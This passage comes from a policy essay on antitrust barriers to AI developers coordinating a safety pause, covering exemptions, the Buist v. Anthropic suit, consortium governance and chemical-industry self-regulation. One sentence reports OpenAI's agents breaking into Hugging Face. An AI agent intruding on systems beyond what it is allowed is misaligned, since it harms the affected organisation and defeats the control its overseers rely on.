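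Even a narrow pause could create legal problems. In the earlier example of Alder, Birch and Cedar, Alder's model failed a hacking test, and both Alder and Birch stopped work for five months. Suppose their customers sue and the court applies the rule of reason, which usually has three steps.

1. The customers must show that the pause harmed competition. They can point to the better models that the two companies would otherwise have released.
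2. The companies must show that it also helped competition. After *Professional Engineers*, they can't safely rely on lives saved. Alder can say that customers want a model that won't attack computer networks and that the pause improved its product. Birch stopped before anyone had found a fault in its model, so it has less to say.
3. The customers can then show that something less restrictive would have worked as well. Birch could have tested its own model immediately and continued if it passed.

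A court could therefore accept Alder's pause and reject Birch's. But Alder could have paused on its own, so coordination adds only the pauses at Birch and similar companies.

### Why a credible pause is easier to attack

The features that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement and what its terms were. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire".

| Feature | Why members want it | How a plaintiff could use it |
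|---|---|---|
| A written promise to stop | Nobody can later deny having made it | It proves the agreement and its terms |
| A duty to report failed tests | Everyone knows when to stop | It shows that each company's output depends on its rivals |
| Inspections | Members can trust that the others have stopped | They show that rivals were policing one another's output |
| A penalty for breaking the promise | Cheating becomes less attractive | It shows that the companies enforced the restriction |

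Developers could stay within the law by leaving all of this out and hoping that everyone slows down, but few would believe that their rivals were slowing down. No developer paused in 2023, even though tens of thousands of people signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause.

A company could get into trouble with competition law gradually. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if others verifiably did the same. One company's opinion is not an agreement, but the statement would look much more like an offer if Anthropic's rivals accepted the condition and all of them began checking one another.

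Embedded evaluators carry relatively low antitrust risk for now, because METR checks Anthropic's promises at Anthropic's invitation. The risk would rise if they regularly told OpenAI how far Anthropic had slowed down so that OpenAI could match it, but the companies would need that information to slow down together.

### Existing protections and their limits

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Congress passed the first version in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was holding back American technology, and broadened it in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they can limit any damages to the actual loss, which would be $200 million instead of $600 million in the earlier example. If they win, they may recover their legal fees.

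The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so a joint project to design safety tests would probably qualify. It excludes agreements that divide a market or restrict the marketing or supply of a member's products. It also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales unless the research reasonably requires them. The act probably would not cover a coordinated pause. It might not cover informal cooperation either, because its protection applies to companies that make or carry out a contract.

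The act also requires courts to use the rule of reason for standards bodies if their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. Three companies are setting up SAFA by themselves, so it might not qualify without broader participation. The clause protects only the standards body, so participating companies have to defend themselves separately.

Felstead would amend the act to allow limits on output that companies can show are linked to reducing a risk. Companies would have to agree on the limits through a transparent process, after a specific trigger such as the discovery of a dangerous new ability. The limits would be temporary and subject to review. Requiring outside review would make it harder for companies to invent a danger as an excuse to pause competition.

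The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to a narrower activity. Companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, defensive measures or related help for cybersecurity purposes. A warning about hackers trying to steal a model's weights fits this description well, much better than a warning that a model helps people make biological weapons. Felstead thinks the act arguably already covers some safety research, but he recommends an explicit exemption.

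The act is also temporary. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November only until 30 January 2026. Since then, the protection has depended on further renewals, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent consortium.

The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". The institute also proposes letting federal enforcers ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. Felstead thinks the draft has considerable merit. A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would protect companies that share information about certain AI threats. Neither proposal would clearly protect an agreement to stop training, because both concern information and assistance.

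Companies can ask the Justice Department about a specific plan without waiting for Congress. In this process, called a business review, the department usually gives one of three answers: it doesn't intend to sue, it will sue, or it won't say. Even if it says it doesn't intend to sue, it can change its mind, and state attorneys general and customers can sue regardless. Felstead suggests that AI developers may have avoided these reviews because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before. A favourable answer would still be useful, particularly for a standards body that wanted to publish its plans anyway.

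The Justice Department and the FTC also used to offer general guidance. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors described "safety zones", where the agencies would presume that a project was legal. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Neither would have helped the leading AI developers much. The second also shows how the aims of antitrust law conflict with those of a pause, since it favored research projects that left at least three strong rivals outside, and a pause works best when every strong rival joins.

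The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against withdrawing them. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into a replacement, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). They asked about subjects including licensing, pricing algorithms and data sharing (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). Several people who responded asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety.

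The agencies were still revising the guidelines in early July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in November. In new guidelines, the agencies could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration could withdraw them, as the last administration did with the earlier ones.

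Another possibility is Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president consult industry and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement can use it as a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. Felstead mentions it as a subject for future research but hasn't worked out how it would apply to AI. The government mostly uses the law to increase production, so it is an odd fit for a slowdown. But a president who believed that uncontrolled AI threatened national security could argue that a slowdown qualifies, and the companies would then have a much better defence than a supportive White House statement would give them.

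### The dispute over an exemption

When Amodei called for pacing in September, he asked the government to mediate discussions between developers "or at least enable" them. He wrote that officials wouldn't have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety rules but didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes both.

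OpenAI's view that companies are already allowed to agree on tests and audits is compatible with Anthropic's view that they need permission to discuss how fast each of them should move. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller supports OpenAI's view, arguing that several existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

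The companies seem to have asked for more after that. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", accusing the companies of wanting protection from competitors.

Ferguson was sceptical too. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. A month earlier, he had described competition among model developers as healthy and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Supporters of pacing see those rapid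 releases as part of the problem.

His suspicion is reasonable, but a company that asks for both an exemption and a law may be sincere. A law would make an exemption less necessary, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but passing one might take years. A company that sincerely feared what could happen in the next twelve months could want an exemption now and a law later. A company that mainly wanted protection from competition would ask for the same things, so the terms it would accept are better evidence of its motives than the request. An honest company should be able to accept an exemption that expires quickly, covers only stated dangers and has officials present at the companies' discussions.

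In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they propose a way to structure talks between the companies until Washington has better leadership.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow down or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful.

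Some of them opposed any special treatment. One argued that developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public, so the government should regulate them directly. Another admitted that legal uncertainty could discourage useful cooperation, but still preferred it to a law full of exceptions, and thought a standards body might work under the current rules.

Experts most often answered that the rule of reason can handle genuine safety cooperation, perhaps with help from business review letters. One expert who took this view warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another supported the letters but had little confidence in the agencies that would write them.

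Another expert pointed out a problem with relying on existing law. If agencies excuse a loss of competition because it makes people safer, they are weighing two different kinds of benefit, which *Professional Engineers* may forbid. They might then have to consider any other social goal a company offered as an excuse. This expert wanted guidance because the agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. At least one other expert was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated without one.

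The panel's preference for guidance makes sense for tests, warnings and standards, which are probably legal already, but is less convincing for a pause. If *Professional Engineers* prevents courts from accepting safety as a justification, the agencies can promise not to sue but can't make the pause legal. Companies that want legal certainty for an agreed slowdown need an act of Congress that either exempts it from antitrust law or requires it.

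### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for those services, and are asking for a jury trial, triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

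The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay partly for the improvements that competition brings, so subscribers get less for their money if the four main rivals agree to improve their models more slowly. The plaintiffs say such an agreement between direct competitors violates Section 1.

All the evidence comes from news reports and what executives said publicly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no leaked emails, minutes of meetings or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say that the companies made their agreement in the open, in three stages:

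- **The offer:** On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down together.
- **The acceptance:** Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals the same day.
- **The confirmation:** On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane, said that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's statement that certain conversations would need a waiver as proof that the companies knew the law might forbid coordination. Altman later said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver, and the plaintiffs present this as proof of intent. They add that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down.

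The plaintiffs don't allege in their complaint that the companies are lying about the danger. They don't need to, because a sincere motive is no defence under the per se rule. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They were sensible to concede this, since US law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, even for rules that would reduce competition.

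The case looks weakest on whether there was an agreement. Anthropic committed only to accepting embedded evaluators. Altman endorsed slower progress but didn't say what OpenAI would stop doing, or when. Executives can agree that an idea is good without promising one another to carry it out. Lehane confirmed work on a standards body, which might have little effect on the speed of AI development.

The plaintiffs can cite *Interstate Circuit* in response, because Amodei openly invited his competitors to act together and they responded within hours. But the film distributors in that case did what the letter asked. The AI plaintiffs sued before anyone could have seen much of a slowdown, and they'll have to show that the companies did more than endorse an essay.

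Proving a loss would also be difficult. Suppose Claude improved by 8 points in a year on some measure of ability. The plaintiffs would have to show that it would have improved by 10 without the agreement, and put a price on the missing 2 points. Even without the agreement, a company could have delayed a model because of a technical problem, a shortage of chips or its own concerns about safety.

The argument about the waiver is inconclusive, because a company that asks whether something is legal may suspect that it isn't, but may also be trying to obey the law. If courts treated the question as evidence of guilt, cautious companies would stop asking it in public.

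In November, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model. Competition law allows a company to do that independently, and Anthropic described the decision as its own. The plaintiffs could still cite the delay as the first sign that companies are carrying out the September agreement, and their argument would be stronger if OpenAI or Google announced a similar delay.

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that no judge had certified the class by 3 October. Certification would let the four plaintiffs represent other subscribers. The case was still at the complaint stage.

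The lawsuit could influence companies even if it fails. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about pacing and the plans for SAFA. Company lawyers may want executives to write fewer such messages, but a consortium depends on frank discussion. A quick dismissal for lack of an agreement would reassure companies only a little, because the judge wouldn't have to decide whether a real agreement to slow down was legal. If the plaintiffs won an order against joint pacing, each developer could still slow down on its own.

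### The European Union and the United Kingdom

A US exemption wouldn't protect developers that sell their models in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and specifically mentions limits on production and technical development. In 2021, the European Commission applied it to fine Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. The Commission punished them for holding back a technology, not for fixing prices. A coordinated pause would also hold back a technology, though the one the carmakers held back reduced harm.

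EU law lets companies defend such an agreement by showing that it has benefits. The agreement must promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the gain, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines how cooperation on AI fits these rules and suggests ways to reduce the conflicts. Joint research is the most likely to qualify, since EU rules expressly recognise that companies with complementary skills can achieve more together. It would be hard to show that a pause by every leading developer left substantial competition in place, because none of them would still be developing more advanced AI.

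European officials don't seem eager to make an exception. In September the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior US official was more open and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 has a similar prohibition and similar conditions for an exemption. In 2023 the UK's competition authority announced that it would interpret those conditions generously when companies cooperate to fight climate change, by counting the benefits to all UK consumers and not only to the companies' customers. The same approach to AI would help developers justify a pause, because most of the people protected by the pause wouldn't be their subscribers.

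## Who belongs and who decides

Competition law treats an agreement more leniently when strong rivals remain outside it, but those rivals are the companies a safety consortium most needs. A few companies with similar interests can agree on demanding rules and keep one another's secrets, but they can't control what anyone else builds. Each developer they admit brings more of the dangerous work under the rules and also makes further agreement harder to reach.

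Suppose a body needs every member's consent to adopt a proposal, and each member has an independent 90% chance of accepting it. A body of six would adopt the proposal 53% of the time, a body of twelve 28% and a body of twenty 12%. If only two-thirds of the members had to agree, the body of twelve would adopt it more than 99% of the time. But companies that lost the vote could leave, so a voluntary body can't make its members do much more than they are willing to do.

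Organisations that ask little of their members grow quickly. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Cisco, IBM, Hugging Face and other partners on 27 July 2026 to build and share open AI tools for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026). Eight days later it had more than 120 members (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which works on common technical standards for AI agents, reached 305 members in under a year, including China's Ant Group. Companies join such bodies to share tools or make their products work together, which is often good for business, and neither body was set up to slow the development of AI models.

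### Who is in the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An applicant must meet three criteria:

- **Capability:** It can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **Safety record:** It publicly acknowledges the risks of frontier models and publishes guidelines for reducing them. It has a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and it supports outside research and evaluations.
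- **Contribution:** It takes part in the Forum's work and helps to pay for it for at least three years.

The Frontier Model Forum defines "frontier" loosely. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer eight months behind the leaders would normally pass the capability test.

Several important developers are outside the Forum but have made promises elsewhere.

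| Developer outside the Forum | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Signed, as xAI | Signed |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Signed |
| Mistral (France) | Signed | No |
| Cohere (Canada) | Signed | No |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai (China) | Signed | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (China) | No | No |

Nvidia and SpaceXAI are also on NIST's published list of participants. In December 2026, after a meeting with King Charles III, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed ten principles for responsible development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

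The Forum's members don't always have better safety records than companies outside it. Meta, a member, and xAI, a non-member, both got a D in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index. Depending on how strictly it is applied, the second criterion might exclude a current member or admit several outsiders.

### A rival at the frontier

SpaceXAI is the closest American example of a frontier rival outside the Forum. Its absence does little to weaken the six members' exchange of warnings, although its own users lose some protection. Its absence matters more when the members adopt standards that cause delays or refusals, because customers who dislike them can switch to SpaceXAI.

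A consortium that includes most frontier developers can still reduce the risk considerably. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18.5%. If three of them adopt standards that halve their own risk, that chance falls to 11.9%. If all four did, it would fall to 9.6%, so three developers achieve about three quarters of the reduction that four would.

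That calculation assumes the fourth developer carries on as before. If it uses its new customers and revenue to race ahead, and its own risk rises from 5% to 12%, the combined chance rises back to 18.4% and the benefit almost disappears. These numbers are invented, but they show why the outsider's reaction can matter more than its size. An agreed pause would give the outsider the most room to react.

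### A developer that releases its weights

People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Some months later, attackers may be able to use a downloadable model to do whatever consortium members refuse to let their own models do.

The best downloadable models are Chinese, and Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost equalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, much sooner than many observers had expected. Members of the Forum also release weights, as Amazon did with its Ergo model on 1 December. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

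When members restrict their own models to prevent misuse, they mainly gain time. If a member's model learns to find serious software flaws in January and a downloadable model can do the same in September, defenders have eight months to use the restricted model to repair their systems. If members first pause for three months, their model gains that ability in April, and defenders have only five months if the downloadable model still arrives in September. A pause can therefore shorten the time defenders have unless it also slows developers outside the consortium, which it might do if they learn by copying members' models.

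Open developers also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used Z.ai's downloadable GLM 5.2 instead. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he thinks a US ban on Chinese open models would do little, because the people likely to misuse them are rarely legitimate American businesses.

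A rule that members must be able to switch off any model they have supplied would exclude developers whose models cannot be withdrawn after release. A consortium could admit them if its rules focused on tests before release, which matter most for such models.

### A company in a state that won't cooperate

A Chinese developer might be unable to join a consortium even if it wanted to. Its government could refuse to let in foreign inspectors, and the US government could object to American companies sharing sensitive findings with the developer. The consortium's members would then have to trust the developer's promises without being able to check them.

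In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous flaws, set up safety teams and be open about what their models can do. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, pointed out that these promises closely resembled those of Western companies. The similarity gives the two sides a starting point for cooperation, though both sets of commitments are voluntary.

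Talks between the US and China have produced little that binds a developer. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

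The incident channel is the most useful result for a consortium. If an American developer discovered a flaw that also affected Chinese models, officials could pass on the warning without admitting a Chinese company to the consortium. None of this would help much with a slowdown. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Huamani and Chan that the coordination it would require between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" at present.

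Access to the American market gives a standards body some influence over foreign companies. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests eventually requiring every frontier model sold in the US to pass the body's tests, wherever it was made and whether or not it is open. But as Kahn points out, a government that built a model for its own military wouldn't care about selling it to Americans.

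### Votes and money

Each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members has one seat on its board. The Forum lists the representatives' titles, most of which are in policy, public affairs or responsible AI. In an early version of *Our purpose*, the Forum promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives. Its current account of its governance doesn't mention one.

The Frontier Model Forum is accepting public comments on its scale for grading jailbreaks until 21 December 2026, according to its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. It will consult its members when it reviews the comments, so the companies still make the final decision.

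Equal votes work reasonably well for choosing research projects, but badly for deciding whether a member's model has failed a safety test. The voters are the member's rivals, who might gain from a failure or might be lenient in the hope of leniency later. Judging safety tests is better left to a shared auditor.

Whoever pays for the body can influence it without a vote by threatening to withdraw their money. If six members had contributed equally to the Forum's 2025 revenue of $3 million, each would have paid $500,000, and losing one would have cut revenue by a sixth. The three-year funding commitment makes that threat less immediate.

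Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They would not let industry fund the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Companies would also have to promise both money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, in a single multiyear agreement, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This looks better than relying on the good character of directors, but someone outside the industry would have to fund the standards, and nobody has yet offered to.

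### Independent directors and the public

Hassabis wants independent experts to hold a majority of seats on his proposed body, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He would also seat representatives of open-source developers. FINRA, which he uses as a model, has more public governors than industry governors.

FINRA's record suggests that a majority of public representatives isn't enough. According to Kahn, its former head of enforcement complained that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Nguyen and colleagues describe "composition drift", in which public representatives acquire new interests and the board's priorities shift with them. A director who hopes to advise an AI company next year, for example, is only formally independent. Fixed terms and a ban on working for consortium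 members for several years afterwards would help, but would also put off some of the best candidates.

Government officials could represent people who will never work for or buy from a member company, but they may want faster development than the companies do. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that Trump threatened frontier developers with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, shortly before inviting their leaders to sign the White House accord. Under the accord, officials can tolerate meetings they like and threaten prosecution over those they don't. Giving such a government a seat in the consortium could let it block attempts to slow development.

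Austin cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. One public representative on a board of nine would make those views harder to ignore but could easily be outvoted every time. The representative's rights to see the evidence, publish a dissent and demand a written answer would matter more than the vote.

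Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the beginning, because officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo won't readily accept standards from an American body funded by American companies. But more seats would give more people access to secrets, and a body that could examine every developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for a small group with security clearance.

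A government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors. The developers' chief executives disagree about how much power officials should have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day, while the body Hassabis proposes would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies.

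### Admission and expulsion

If current members judge an applicant's safety record, they are deciding whether to help a competitor. They should publish the standard they apply and let an independent panel hear appeals, which would also make an antitrust complaint about exclusion less likely to succeed.

Expelling a company for ignoring safety rules ends whatever access the other members had to it, even though its systems are the ones they most need to watch. A better first penalty would take away its vote and its right to advertise its membership, while the warnings and inspections continued.

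Members should set such penalties in advance, because a body that depends on the industry may hesitate to use them. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" so that investors would know to avoid them. Kahn reports that it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG, a consulting firm, studied public records and found at least 13 that deserved the label. An AI consortium could apply the penalty automatically when, for example, a developer releases a model before the agreed tests finish.

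### How a cheap rule shuts out a small company

Suppose a consortium requires every member to have four safety engineers on duty at all hours, so that someone can act on a warning within minutes. After allowing for weekends, holidays and illness, each member needs about 20 engineers. At $400,000 each, the team costs $8 million a year.

If membership required a team of 20, a company with 5,000 employees would need 0.4% of its staff and might already have the team, while a company with 60 employees would need a third of its staff. The smaller company would probably stay out, even if its models were just as safe, and customers who insisted on membership would buy from its larger rivals.

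Exempting small companies would remove the burden, but a small company can build a dangerous model, particularly as training becomes cheaper. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which is a better test because it depends on what a model can do. However, a small company that reaches the frontier would suddenly face the full cost. Ten such companies could share one duty team for $800,000 each, or the largest members could pay for it.

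### The capture argument

Critics fear regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, objected in his response to Amodei's September essay that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would set the standards for everyone and decide how fast the technology should advance. If AI is as important as they believe, he wrote, its rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

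Gomez has a commercial interest too. In June, Gomez (2026) warned that countries had become dangerously dependent on a few big technology companies, and Cohere sells an alternative to them. According to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, Cohere has released its most powerful language model openly. His interest is a reason to check his argument, as with Amodei, but the question of why companies in one country should set the pace for the rest still needs an answer.

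Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, accepts that Amodei is sincere. He objects that each of Amodei's proposals suits Anthropic, for example by requiring its rivals to do the kinds of testing and auditing it already does, and that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also thinks that evaluators inside a company will fail unless they are backed by government penalties. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

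Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture" for using fear of AI to win government rules. Yet Sacks thought Hassabis's industry-funded body had merit and preferred it to direct regulation, according to Kahn. Sacks fears that a company will use the government against its competitors. This is nearly the opposite of Karpf's fear that companies will escape the government altogether, so a body that satisfied one of them would probably alarm the other.

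OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replied to this kind of criticism before most of it appeared. It argues that safety rules shouldn't lock the industry's present structure into law, in keeping with OpenAI's view that elected governments should decide the pace. But under its plan, the government's testers could only recommend changes to a model, not block it, and a developer could release the model if the testers missed their deadline, so the company would keep the most important decision, whether to release.

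The companies' best reply is that the people who build these systems know the most about them. A board of outsiders might demand tests that miss the real danger or ban something harmless. Nguyen and colleagues, who are critical of self-regulation, agree that expertise in testing frontier models is now concentrated in private companies. This is a good reason to consult the companies' engineers but a weak one for giving the companies votes, since the board can hear their advice and then decide without them, as a jury does with expert witnesses.

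Hassabis proposes that the standards body develop its first tests with AI developers and later write its own secret tests, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. The body would need skilled staff who weren't hoping to join the companies they tested. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator earning a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply for one.

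## How similar bodies have worked in other industries

AI companies argue that they should help to police themselves, as chemical manufacturers, reactor owners, geneticists and stockbrokers have done, some of them for decades. The results have varied widely. Members of one programme polluted more than comparable non-members, while another programme probably made nuclear power safer.

### Responsible Care

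In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry suffered because most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% a decade earlier. In October 1989 the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a set of rules that every member had to adopt.

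*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes an industry association's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies should do but let them choose what results to aim for. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could do so by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

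US factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could test whether the programme worked. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

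Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong to the programme. Neither of two analyses found that it helped. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for the fixed characteristics of each company or facility, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this second test was weak.

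The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. But after 1990, only non-members improved faster than before. An association that published only its members' figures could have shown a large improvement that its programme had not caused. King and Lenox suspect that membership acted as a "smoke screen" that made poor performers hard to tell from good ones. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join to hide among the others, and moral hazard when members slack off because nobody is checking.

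These comparisons are hard to interpret because companies choose whether to join. If the companies whose pollution is hardest to reduce are the ones that join, the programme will look useless even if it helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem partly by using the fact that a firm normally joins with all its plants at once. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades a company to join, its plant in Louisiana joins too, for a reason unrelated to how hard the Louisiana plant is to clean up. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme comes closer to measuring the effect of membership.

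The study covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by 4% a year, so membership set a plant back by nearly four years. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found an increase, of 7 to 9%, in only some of its analyses. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found an average benefit.

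The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that the programme did much better on accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* examined 304 accidents that each killed at least one person or put three in hospital. It estimated that the programme prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 plants owned by members, a reduction of 69%.

That estimate depends on a large adjustment. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The 69% figure is based on the assumption that they would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the rate elsewhere. The result was also significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually want. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per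 100 plants. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but perhaps far fewer than the 69% estimate implies.

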